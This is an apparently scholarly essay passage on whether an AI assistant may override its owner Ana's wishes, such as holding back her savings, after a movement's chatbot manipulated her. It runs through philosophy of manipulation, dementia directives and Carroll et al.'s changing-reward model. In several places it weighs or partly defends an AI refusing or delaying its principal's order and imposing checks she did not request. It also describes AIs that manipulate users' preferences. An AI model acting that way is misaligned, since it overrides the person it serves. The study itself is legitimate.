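### The argument that there is no difference

Philosophers have long discussed whether a manipulator matters, in connection with free will. Incompatibilists deny that anyone can be free in a deterministic world, and many of them rely on what they call the manipulation argument. As De Marco and Cyr describe it, the argument usually begins with someone in a deterministic universe whom others manipulate into acting, for example by brain surgery. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, gives one version roughly as follows:

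1. A manipulated agent is not free.
2. A manipulated agent does not differ, in any way that matters to freedom, from an agent in a deterministic world.
3. So an agent in a deterministic world is not free.

In Derk Pereboom's example, neuroscientists manipulate Professor Plum into killing a woman. Plum reasons about what to do, has no irresistible desire, and wants to be moved by the desire he acts on. He seems to meet every condition compatibilists usually set for freedom, yet many people feel he is not free.

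The same reasoning causes trouble for Ana's AI. If the AI may disregard her loyalty because the movement caused it, then it may also disregard a loyalty caused by a tumour that left her in the same condition. She didn't choose the causes of her old values either, so the AI could end up disregarding anything she has ever wanted.

"Hard-line" compatibilists avoid this by denying the first step. They say a manipulated person is free if her psychology is in order, so the AI should obey Ana whether a movement or a tumour changed her. Frankfurt took this line but made an exception that helps with the hacked stimulator. In 1975 he distinguished a manipulator who keeps interfering with someone's mind from one who gives her a stable character and then leaves her alone. Only the first clearly makes her unfree. An attacker who adjusts Ana's stimulator every day would be the first kind, and a chatbot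 that won her over and then stopped talking to her would be closer to the second.

"Soft-line" compatibilists deny the second step, saying that manipulation usually damages the abilities that freedom requires. Sripada describes two ways this could happen. A manipulator may corrupt his victim's information, or he may instil attitudes that conflict with older ones the victim still holds. Both could be true of Ana, since the chatbot may have kept things from her and she may still love her mother. But a tumour could leave her with the same conflict, and a badly informed newspaper could mislead her just as much. So on the soft-line view, the manipulator matters only because he is a likely cause of the damage.

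*Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* quotes Mele's zygote argument, which involves manipulation without damage. A goddess called Diana assembles a fertilised egg so that the person who grows from it will, thirty years later, do what she wants. He becomes an ideally self-controlled adult, and she overwrites no earlier values because he never had any. Sripada does not think such cases make people feel that the agent is unfree. If he is right, Ana's defenders can say that the movement wronged her by changing a person who already existed. But a tumour also changes a person who already exists, so this doesn't distinguish the movement from a tumour.

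Buckareff (2025) describes "source-compatibilists", for whom freedom depends only on the actual process that leads to a decision. On that view, an attacker who is adjusting the current while Ana decides could matter because he is part of the process. A movement that finished its work a year ago is not part of it, unless what it did still affects how she reasons.

### How people judge manipulated agents

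Most people seem to think that a manipulator makes a difference. In Sripada's first experiment, 240 people read about Bill, who calmly decides to kill a woman he hates and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. Half of them read that a scientist had secretly raised Bill to hate her. The others read that the scientist had only planned to do so, and that Bill came to hate her by chance. In the chance version, 91% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% in the manipulation version.

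A second group of 120 people read the manipulation version with an extra paragraph saying that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about the woman, and had hopes and values like anyone else. This time 66% agreed that he acted freely. Sripada also asked people whether Bill had been misinformed and whether the killing reflected who he was deep down. In the first experiment, the answers accounted for 82% of the manipulator's effect on judgements of free will. He concluded that people excuse Bill because they think manipulation has damaged him.

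That supports the soft line, but not conclusively. People gave all these answers in one sitting, so some may have decided Bill was not free and then described him to match. In *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, Bjornsson also cites critics who think Sripada misused this type of statistical model in related work.

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), kept the manipulated people's situation the same and varied only what the third party intended. In their main story, a government destroys food supplies, and hungry workers who know nothing about its plans raid a village and kill people. In the first study, 78 participants blamed the workers less if the government had wanted the raid (an average rating of 4.35) than if it had destroyed the food by mistake (5.32). In the second study, the government always wanted a raid. The 334 participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking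 the village the government had in mind (3.89) than for attacking another one (4.27).

Later studies with other stories found the same pattern. When the third party intended the result, participants tended to see him as having made the others act, and this explained the drop in blame better than the idea that some of the blame had shifted to him. The workers faced the same hunger either way, so it is hard to see how the government's private wishes could make them less free. People may be noticing a real form of control, or they may just tend to treat whoever planned an outcome as its cause.

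Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which feature of manipulation matters in seven experiments with 480 people each. In one story, a tourist drops a drug into a businessman's coffee to make him want to kill, and he kills a man. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills the man to avoid being scalded. People held the businessman much less responsible when the tourist had drugged him. Averaged over all the stories, the ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were 3.52 with a manipulator and 5.74 without one.

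Replacing the pigeon with a person who acted by accident made no significant difference, so a human cause alone was not enough to lower the ratings. The largest drop came from bypassing, in which the manipulator implants the desire directly. The average rating was 5.42 when he intended the killing but worked by changing the other person's surroundings, and 3.63 when he bypassed the person's thinking. This fits Mele's theory quite well, and it suggests people would judge the hacked Ana more leniently than the Ana who talked to a chatbot.

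But bypassing may be only part of the explanation. Murray and Lombrozo report an experiment by Feltz (2013) that comes closest to the case of Ana and the tumour. A brain tumour that "manipulated" someone reduced his perceived responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. So people seem to care both about how the change happened and about whether someone caused it.

These results are limited evidence about what Ana's AI should do. The participants in the three sets of experiments were mostly or entirely Americans recruited online. They judged blame for killings, not whether an assistant may hold back its owner's money. A person can also be less to blame for a decision and still have the right to make it. One extra paragraph nearly doubled the share of people who thought Bill was free, which suggests that their judgements depend heavily on how someone tells the story.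 An AI that presented Ana's history to her sister, or to a court, would have the same influence over the answer.

### What a culprit adds

If a tumour can make Ana's loyalty less than fully her own, the same soft paternalist grounds could justify her AI in holding the transfer while she sees a doctor, even though no one has manipulated her. But a manipulator gives the AI further reasons to act, and most of them concern him more than her.

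One is that he is doing something wrong, so the AI can report the movement, help Ana's family seek the money back, and block messages that deceive her. It can do part of this for the sake of the movement's other targets. A tumour does not wrong Ana, so anything the AI does about it has to be for her sake or her family's, and is more likely to be paternalistic.

Unlike a tumour, a manipulator can also adapt to the AI's checks. If the AI announces that it will release the savings once Ana has talked to someone outside the movement, the chatbot can tell her which answers will satisfy the AI and warn her that her sister will cry. The AI may then need a longer delay or a less predictable check than it would for an illness. Refusing could also protect other people, because more people will have an incentive to manipulate if AIs routinely pay out after a successful manipulation. This reason doesn't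 apply to tumours, since an AI's policy won't make them more common.

The manipulator's aim is evidence too. The stranger's pamphlet contained the same arguments for every reader, whereas the chatbot could try one argument after another until one persuaded Ana. Her agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the arguments were good. This is a reason for her to reconsider them, and for the AI to tell her so, but it does not prove that they were bad, because honest people also look for the argument that will persuade their listener.

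Finally, as long as the movement can reach Ana, she is subject to its will, and it may ask for her house next. This is the strongest reason to treat the attacker differently from the tumour, and it supports cutting off his access even if he means well, as Betty's parents do. But the same reasoning applies to the AI, which cannot free Ana from domination by subjecting her to its own will. If it holds the only credentials to her account, it has power over her even if it never refuses an order, just as the kindly owner has power over the slave.

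Most of these reasons weaken once the manipulator is gone. Suppose the movement collapses soon after winning Ana over, and she wants to give her savings to an ordinary charity with the same aims. The AI has no one left to stop or outwit, and no one is giving Ana orders. It can still ask whether her loyalty is her own, as it could if a tumour had caused it, but it can no longer claim to be protecting her from anyone.

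## Which of the principal's values should be the baseline

An AI that sets out to defend Ana's values has to choose which ones to defend, whether a movement, a tumour or a pamphlet changed her. The values she held before the change are the obvious choice, but it is hard to say why they should have authority over the ones she holds now. Her old values also came from outside, since her family and her AI helped to form them.

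Suppose instead that Ana grew up in the movement, and its schools taught her to give the movement most of her income. At thirty she spends three months talking to a chatbot run by former members, decides to leave, and tells her AI to stop the monthly payments. An AI that defended her earlier values would keep making the payments. Hardly anyone would call that defending her autonomy, so values can't get their authority from having come first.

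On a historical account, Ana's childhood values may never have been hers either, because the movement instilled them. The AI would then have no earlier values of her own to use as the baseline, and would have to choose between two sets that other people deliberately gave her.

### A model in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned this choice into mathematics. Developers usually train an AI to maximise one fixed reward function, a rule that gives a score to each thing the AI might do. In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, as they call their model, the person's scoring rule can change, and the AI can change it. The model has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

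- S is the set of possible states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of possible cognitive states of the person. Each state θ includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the AI takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives to that step when she is in state θ.

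A policy specifies what the AI does in every situation. With a fixed reward function, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score. When a person's values can change, the same person may score the same step differently before and after the change, so somebody first has to decide which scores to add up. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every state the person could reach.

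Their main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob gives the influence −100 and inaction +10. The changed Bob gives the influence +100 and inaction −100. (The scores for inaction come from a second story in the paper's appendix, which has the same mathematics.)

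Suppose the AI adds up the score that Bob gives at each moment. Over two steps, the total is 20 if the AI leaves him alone and −100 + 100 = 0 if it influences him, so it leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so the AI makes him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for models with two cognitive states in which the person can't return from the second to the first. An AI that adds up scores this way and plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the changed person's long-run average score can be higher than any the unchanged person could have. By this method, a movement could justify converting Ana by making her fervent enough.

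### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, each a different answer to the question of whose scores count.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Influences him, given three steps or more | Later enthusiasm can outweigh any earlier objection |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Influences him | Earlier objections count for nothing |
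| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he starts out changed | It locks in the starting values |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had at each step if the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone | It gives up on improving his values and can still allow harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the AI may not alter how he would have developed | Leaves him alone | It often permits little except inaction |
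| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone, unless he has already changed | One step can be enough to influence someone |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every state Bob could reach must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | It often permits only inaction |

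The last objective, ParetoUD, also rules out any policy if another permitted policy does better for one state and no worse for the rest. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

Ana's defenders will probably favor initial reward, which holds the AI to the values she started with. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts work, it will keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he recovers his original views, it will influence him back toward the conspiracy theories. Likewise, if Ana already belongs to the movement when the AI starts work, it will keep paying the movement after she leaves. Initial reward also doesn't reliably preserve the starting values. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher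 Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. He becomes one with his AI's encouragement and finds that he hates the life. An AI following initial reward will keep encouraging him anyway.

### The same numbers with a different story

In the appendix story, a tired woman is scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and inaction at +10. Once she is energised, she values a nudge at +100 and inaction at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she will be too tired to want it.

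Her case is mathematically the same as Bob's, but many people would be glad to have the trainer and horrified by Bob's AI. If both reactions are right, no general formula based only on the numbers can give the right answer in both cases. Internalists have a similar problem with Mele's Ann and Beth.

One could object that the model leaves out something important, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on this omission. In the model, Bob can score what the AI does, but he can't directly score a change in his own values. They suggest that the model could let him do so, and he might then rate becoming a conspiracy theorist as terrible and becoming fitter as welcome, however he would feel afterwards. That would bring the model closer to Christman's test, in which a person judges how she came by a desire. But the original Bob and the changed Bob could disagree about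 the change, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

### When somebody else changes Bob

Carroll and colleagues ask what an AI should do when the AI itself might change someone. In Ana's case, somebody else wants to change her. Below, this report extends Carroll and colleagues' example to such a case.

Suppose a third party sends Bob conspiracy content at every step, and it reaches him unless the AI blocks it. Bob's scores still depend on what he sees. The original Bob gives −100 to a step where he sees the content and +10 to a step where he doesn't, while the changed Bob gives +100 and −100. As before, seeing the content changes him by the next step, and a step without it returns him to his original state. The AI and the third party interact with him for three steps.

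The paper defines the natural evolution of a person's values as how they would change if the AI did nothing. An AI influences the person if its policy makes those values change differently. This definition worked well when Bob's own AI was the only threat to him. With an attacker present, Bob's "natural" course is to become a conspiracy theorist, so an AI that blocks the attack is the one that counts as influencing him.

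The table shows the total score for three policies. The natural-shifts column uses the original Bob's score for the first step and the changed Bob's score for the other two, because those are the values Bob would have had at each step without the AI's help.

| Policy | Original Bob (initial reward) | Changed Bob | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −300 | +300 | +100 |
| Block every time | +30 | −300 | −190 |
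| Block once, then stop | −190 | +100 | +210 |

An AI that optimizes initial reward blocks the content every time, as Ana's defenders would want. But this depends on when the AI first recorded Bob's values. If it had recorded them a day after the attack succeeded, it would let the content through and count blocking as the harm.

Natural shifts gives a stranger answer. The AI blocks the content at the first step but then lets it in, because Bob would want it by now if the AI hadn't blocked it. Since the AI did block it, Bob doesn't want it, and the AI is acting on preferences he never developed.

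Under unambiguous desirability, the AI can't block the content at all. A permitted policy must be at least as good as inaction for both the current Bob and the Bob whose values the content would change, and the changed Bob does worse each time the AI blocks something. His objection is enough to stop the AI, even though he doesn't exist yet and never will if the AI acts. A rule designed to keep an AI from imposing on people therefore lets the attacker prevent it from protecting Bob.

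One fix is to leave the attacker out of the baseline and compare each policy with a world that contains neither the attack nor the AI's response. Bob's natural course is then to remain as he was, so under all three objectives, the AI should block the content every time. But somebody has to decide which outside influences to leave out. Leaving out the chatbot but keeping Bob's sister presupposes that the chatbot is illegitimate, while leaving out both means that the AI must protect him from his sister too.

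It can also be unclear what "doing nothing" means for an assistant that is always running. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the recommender's default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Ana's AI already sorts her messages. If doing nothing means leaving her spam filter on, and the filter catches the chatbot's messages, then the AI protects her by doing nothing and influences her only if it lets them through.

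### Formal work with outsiders in it

More recent formal work includes outsiders, but they usually target something other than the principal's values. *Loyal Agents* (2026) models a principal, an agent and an opponent who interacts strategically with the agent. The opponent may mix manipulative material with legitimate information, and a loyal agent must resist the manipulation and protect the principal's exploitable secrets. Such an agent would help if the movement tried to talk Ana's AI into sending the money, but the movement influences Ana instead, and she gives the order herself.

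*Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how groups could govern deployed AI agents, comes closer. It calls a system δ-robust if the system reaches the decision that people's true preferences would have produced, whenever their preferences after manipulation differ from the true ones by no more than δ. The paper lists this as an open target. Under this definition, Ana's AI would act as if the movement had never reached her, provided that the movement had not changed her preferences by more than δ. But it has changed them a great deal, and the definition takes her true preferences as given, when they are what is in dispute.

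Updating the baseline regularly doesn't avoid the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises both alignment methods that adopt one fixed set of values and those that personalise an assistant to whatever preferences it currently infers. A fixed baseline would hold Ana to her old values even if she had good reasons to change them, while an AI that updated its baseline every month would be working for the movement by the fourth month. Asking Ana to describe her values may not help either. According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), people who do this in free text often give ideological slogans instead of personal values, which lets whoever controls the framing influence the AI.

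*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that shapes a user's wishes towards its own ends while appearing to serve them. The movement would be doing this with two systems, since its chatbot shapes Ana's wishes and her own assistant, which has no stake in the matter, carries them out.

### Parfit's Russian

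Philosophers discussed conflicts between earlier and later selves long before anyone modelled them for AI. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes Parfit's best-known case. A young nineteenth-century Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will automatically give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self".

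In middle age he does ask, and she refuses. Parfit approves, because he thinks personal identity consists in overlapping psychological connections, such as memories and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When they are weak enough, we can speak of a new self. On this view, only the young man to whom the wife made her promise could release her from it, and he no longer exists.

If this is right, Ana's AI could say that it works for the woman who set it up and that the convert has no power to dismiss it. The AI wouldn't have to show that the movement manipulated her, because the Russian's ideals simply faded. This makes the argument too strong for the defenders' purposes, since it would let an AI hold people to commitments that they had outgrown in the ordinary way. The argument also doesn't consistently favor prudence. An AI that always sided with the earlier self would protect Ana's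 savings, as she once wanted, but it would also give away the Russian's land, even though he now wants to keep it.

Beck shows that the case fails even if we accept Parfit's view of promises, on which one self cannot bind another. The young Russian is trying to give away land that only his later self will inherit. If that later self is a different party, the young man has no right to give it away. The same problem arises for Ana if her AI treats the convert as a stranger. The savings would then belong either to a woman who no longer exists or to the one who is asking for them.

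He adds that the husband still has many of his old memories, traits and projects. His wife made her promise to the whole man, not just to the socialist in him, so he keeps some of his right to release her. Ana's case seems even clearer. After three months she still has her job, her memories and her sense of humour, and the movement has changed only some of what she cares about. Her AI may doubt that a particular loyalty is hers, but it can't plausibly treat her as a different person.

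Beck points out that twenty years will also have changed the wife, so she may no longer be the self who promised. But a wife who has grown older with her husband may understand why he changed his mind. An AI could keep the exact wording of an old instruction for decades, but that wording would not reflect anything either of them had learned since.

### Earlier wishes in dementia

Medicine has had to deal with a real version of this conflict. A competent person signs a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she develops dementia. Years later she has dementia, and she wants to live. Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argued that her right to autonomy requires others to follow the directive. (He was a legal philosopher, and is not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism.)

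Dworkin rejected the idea that we respect people's choices because they know their own interests best, since we also let people smoke when they admit that it is bad for them. He thought autonomy matters because it lets each person shape her life according to her own character and convictions. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general capacity to do this, but she had it when she signed her advance directive. He therefore argued that her earlier decision still holds, even if it conflicts with what she wants now. He called this precedent autonomy, and admitted that some of its consequences would outrage many people.

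The limits he places on the idea matter most for Ana. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If the patient begs in a moment of weakness while still competent, the doctors should give him the transfusion, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow, because his plea is a new exercise of autonomy that cancels the document. But if he begs after an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled on recovering, giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. An earlier decision binds only if the person did not change his mind while he was still competent.

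Ana is far more like the competent Witness. She runs her life around a coherent set of convictions, so her order to send the money seems to cancel whatever she wanted before. Her AI might cite Dworkin's remark that a patient has perhaps lost the relevant capacity if his choices break radically with his earlier values. But Dworkin was writing about people with dementia, and every sudden religious convert makes choices like that. The AI would need to show that the manipulation took away Ana's control of her life, and that argument again depends on a historical account of autonomy.

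Dworkin also required an actual past decision that anticipated the circumstances. A choice that only fits the person's old habits doesn't qualify, because respecting her autonomy doesn't entitle others to construct the life they think most consistent for her. The thirty-day instruction would count as a decision about the movement if Ana had given it, but years of records showing that she was thrifty and loved her family would not.

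In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) replied that directives to hasten death should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. The disagreement is partly about two kinds of interest. Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure a casual player gets from golf, from critical interests, which make a person's life genuinely worse if unmet. Dworkin generally gave critical interests priority, which was one of his reasons for following the directive.

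Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's claims that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they lack the capacity for autonomy. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends some right for these patients to make present choices, because making them gives a sense of liberty. According to *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, Jeff McMahan agrees with Dworkin that the earlier competent person's values should prevail.

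This dispute gives Ana's AI limited support. Dworkin and McMahan put the earlier self first because the later one has lost her competence, but Ana is still competent. If Jaworska is right that even people with dementia can have values that deserve respect, the case for respecting Ana's current values is even stronger. Dresser's concern for the patient's present life could support either making the transfer or holding it, because Ana is happy in the movement but will need money to live on. If the AI held the transfer so that she would have that money, it would be protecting her welfare and could not claim to speak for the old Ana.

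### After years of living by them

Now suppose ten years have passed. Ana works for the movement, has married another member and has raised a child in it. Her savings are still in the bank, and she again tells her AI to hand them over. Treating the woman of ten years ago as the real Ana seems much less reasonable than it did after three months, because the AI would have to take apart most of the life she has now to restore her old values.

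*Constructive Alignment* reviews research showing that people often come to like an option more after choosing it, especially when their preferences were weak or uncertain. People also persist with failing projects because of what they have already put into them. Ana gave up her family for the movement, so leaving would mean admitting that she lost them for nothing. Her loyalty could therefore deepen every year even if she never had a good reason for it.

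But marriages and careers entrench people's values in much the same way. If entrenchment disqualified Ana's loyalty, it would also disqualify much of what people over forty care about. What she did during the ten years is a better guide to whether the loyalty is hers. Suppose the chatbot stopped talking to her in the fourth month. Since then she has worked alongside outsiders, read the movement's critics, quarrelled with its leaders and thought seriously about leaving, and she has stayed. She has often used her own capacities to examine the loyalty, and it is doubtful that she meets Mele's condition of being practically unable to shed it. I think her AI should treat the loyalty as hers. If she had instead spent the ten years only among members, talking to the chatbot every night, those years would give the AI little more reason to do so than the first three months did.

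Accepting that the values are now Ana's does not excuse how the movement produced them, though it may seem to reward manipulators who keep recruits long enough to turn them into genuine believers. Her loyalty could be her own and she could still have a claim against the movement for deceiving her, just as someone kidnapped as a child may love the country she was taken to and still have a claim against her kidnappers.

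None of this implies a specific number of years. The time limit on Singapore's restriction orders curbs the power of the police, but it doesn't settle whose values the victim holds when the order expires. An AI could similarly limit its own power by giving its doubts less weight as Ana gets more chances to reconsider. It should not count time when it kept those chances from her, for instance by hiding letters from former members because it thought they would upset her.

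### Endorsement that somebody designed

Ana may say after ten years that joining was the best thing she ever did. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with a similarly satisfied person, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The AI was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She endorses what the AI did, although it would have horrified her at the start.

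An AI that aims at final reward gets full credit for this. With Bob it needs only one step, not three, to produce a man who approves of what it has just done. If later endorsement could justify a change, the most thorough manipulation would be the best justified. Christman's test had the same problem. Ronald Dworkin's Witness case suggests the same conclusion. The doctors may not refuse a competent man's request merely because he will regret it tomorrow, so it would be odd if a manipulator could justify changing someone merely because she will be glad of it later.

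But many respectable ways of influencing people also aim to win their approval later. A violin teacher hopes that a reluctant pupil will one day be grateful, and a therapist hopes that a patient will come to value being less afraid. So even if someone designed a change to win Ana's approval, that alone doesn't make her approval worthless.

A more useful question is whether Ana could have withheld her approval. Many children come to hate the violin and tell their teachers, so a pupil's gratitude is some evidence about the lessons. If an attacker sets a brain stimulator to make Ana content with whatever the stimulator does, she would be content however bad the change was for her, and her AI can learn nothing about the change from her contentment.

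The chatbot case falls somewhere in between, and the AI can look at what happened to other recruits. If many of them later left and said they regretted joining, Ana could probably have done the same, so her decision to stay deserves some weight. If every recruit is as grateful as she is, the movement may be good for its members, or its chatbot may be very effective at making them feel grateful.

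## Whether manipulation can be recognised without judging the new values

Ana's gratitude is poor evidence of how the movement won her over, so her AI might instead look at what the chatbot did. If the AI can recognise manipulation by its method alone, it can protect her without judging the movement, just as an election observer can report stuffed ballot boxes whichever party benefited. But if it has to ask whether loyalty to the movement is good to have, it is applying its own standards to her life, and the charge of paternalism becomes much harder to answer.

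The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats identifying manipulation and evaluating it morally as separate but not entirely independent questions. In one of its examples, Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about her plans so that she will change them. Most people would call that manipulation, but if her plans are seriously immoral, perhaps it isn't, since guilt may be what she ought to feel. Similarly, if the chatbot makes Ana feel guilty about keeping her savings while the people the movement helps go hungry, whether that is manipulation or a fair moral point depends partly on whether she owes those people anything.

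### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion are more open, because a person who receives an argument or a threat usually knows how she is being influenced.

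A neutral AI can apply much of this. Whether the movement hid its ownership of the chatbot is a factual question, which the AI can investigate without having any opinion about the movement. But deciding what counts as "exploiting" requires a value judgement. Susser and colleagues face this problem with nudges, small changes to how a choice is presented that make people more likely to choose one way. They ask whether a nudge is hidden, and whether it exploits people's vulnerabilities or tries to correct them. A nutrition label is open and helps people think. A cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level is plausibly manipulative, though they add that it may still be justified.

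Ana was lonely when she met the chatbot. The movement may have exploited that vulnerability to recruit her, or it may have done something closer to correcting it by bringing her into a community where she stopped being lonely. Both descriptions fit the same messages, and the AI could choose between them only if it had a view on whether life in the movement is good for her.

Manipulation may not have to be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, describes Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts anyway. Klenk thinks they are manipulating her in plain sight. He adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the victim uncovered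 it, which would put the responsibility in the wrong place.

This objection matters for Ana because her AI has already told her who runs the chatbot. If the chatbot carries on as before, and just as successfully, it would be odd to say that it stopped manipulating her on the day she found out. Susser and colleagues partly answer the objection by saying that people can allow for an influence once they know about it. Ana can allow for who runs the chatbot, but she may find it harder to allow for the order in which it raised its points over three months, which she probably never noticed.

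### Leading someone away from an ideal

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed an account in 1996 that also covers open manipulation. Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal in this account. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation. Desires should fit what a person believes she has reason to do. Emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. A manipulator intentionally moves someone away from these ideals or stops her from getting closer to them.

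People disagree about what is relevant and how much fear or shame a situation calls for, so the account has to specify whose ideals count. Noggle considered three answers:

- They could be objective ideals. Noggle doubted that there is an objective standard for emotions, and an AI that claimed to apply one would probably be applying its developer's.
- They could be the target's own ideals. Noggle objected that an influencer who did not know them could then never tell whether he was manipulating her. In Ana's case, the AI would also have to choose between the ideals she had four months ago and the ones she has now.
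- They could be the influencer's ideals for the target. Noggle chose this answer, so on his account the movement manipulates Ana if it tells her things it thinks are false, or plays on fears it thinks are groundless.

On Noggle's answer, the AI doesn't have to rely on its own values, since it only has to find out what the movement believes. But the answer implies that sincere people do not manipulate. Noggle accepted this even for a racist who stirs up racial fear because he thinks that fear is appropriate.

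Werner questions Noggle's account with the example of a racist school principal who believes that a student from an oppressed group ought to fear people like him and obey them without thinking. He speaks to her in a way meant to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. On Noggle's account, he seems not to be manipulating her, because he is bringing her closer to what he considers her ideal condition. By the same reasoning, the leaders of a movement would not be manipulating recruits if they sincerely believed that recruits should stop thinking for themselves.

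Werner concludes that we cannot identify manipulation without asking whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person's good are valid. He wants the account to require the influencer to make some effort to see things from that person's position. An AI that followed his view would have to judge whether the movement's idea of a good life for Ana had anything to do with Ana. That is less intrusive than deciding how she should live, but it is not neutral about the movement's values.

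### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account concerns how the manipulator chooses his means. Slightly simplified, M aims to manipulate S if and only if:

1. M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by using a certain method;
2. M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this "careless" influence. He now calls it indifference because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "careless" too often suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan very carefully. A movement could put enormous effort into its chatbot and still be indifferent in his sense if it would send Ana whichever message was most likely to recruit her, whether or not the message helped her see why she should join.

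Of the three accounts, this one comes closest to what the AI's defenders need. The AI only has to find out whether the movement cared about showing Ana good reasons to join, without deciding whether she has such reasons. Klenk says that his account identifies manipulation without moralising. He contrasts it with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account, on which an influence is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity for reflection. How much engagement is sufficient depends on a prior view of how people ought to influence one another.

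Klenk's definition only postpones the value judgement, though. Many parents count as manipulators under it, because they use whatever works to get small children to brush their teeth, and Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. So even if the AI establishes that the movement manipulated Ana, it still has to decide whether that was wrong enough to justify interfering.

The account is also hard for Ana's AI to apply, because the best evidence of indifference is in how the movement built the chatbot, and the AI sees only the messages. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) point out that researchers dispute whether such models have beliefs or intentions. They describe one approach that looks at the model's behaviour or training instead. If the developers rewarded the chatbot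 for each new recruit, there is no need to establish what it intended, but the movement is unlikely to share its training records.

Klenk also defines the act of manipulating, not the state of having been manipulated. If the message most likely to recruit Ana happened to be a sound argument, and she joined because of it, the indifferent movement still manipulated her, but she may hold her new values for good reasons.

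Each of these accounts needs a standard for honest persuasion, for what counts as a weakness, or for when indifference is acceptable, but none requires the AI to decide whether the movement's cause is worthwhile. Those standards are values too, but Ana is much more likely to share them than to share her AI's opinion of the movement. For example, she could have objected to lying to recruits before she joined and still object to it now. An AI that holds the movement to standards she still accepts is easier to defend against the charge of paternalism than one that thinks she has picked the wrong cause.

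### Four signs and the conversions they would wrongly flag

In practice, an AI would probably look for warning signs instead of applying a definition. Four plausible signs are concealment, rapid change, isolation from other views, and loyalty that ends once the person learns all the facts. None of these depends on what the movement stands for, but an AI relying on any of them would also flag people who changed sincerely.

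Concealment is the sign that fits Ana best, because the movement hid that it ran her companion. But suppose a man's friend cooks him vegetarian dinners for a year, hoping he will give up meat but never saying so. The man begins to read about farming, visits two farms, and stops eating meat. His friend concealed a purpose, yet the man examined the question for himself. It would help to ask whether knowing the hidden fact would have changed how he weighed the evidence. He would learn little about farm animals from his friend's hopes. Ana, however, can understand a good deal about why her companion agreed with her so often once she knows it is a recruiter.

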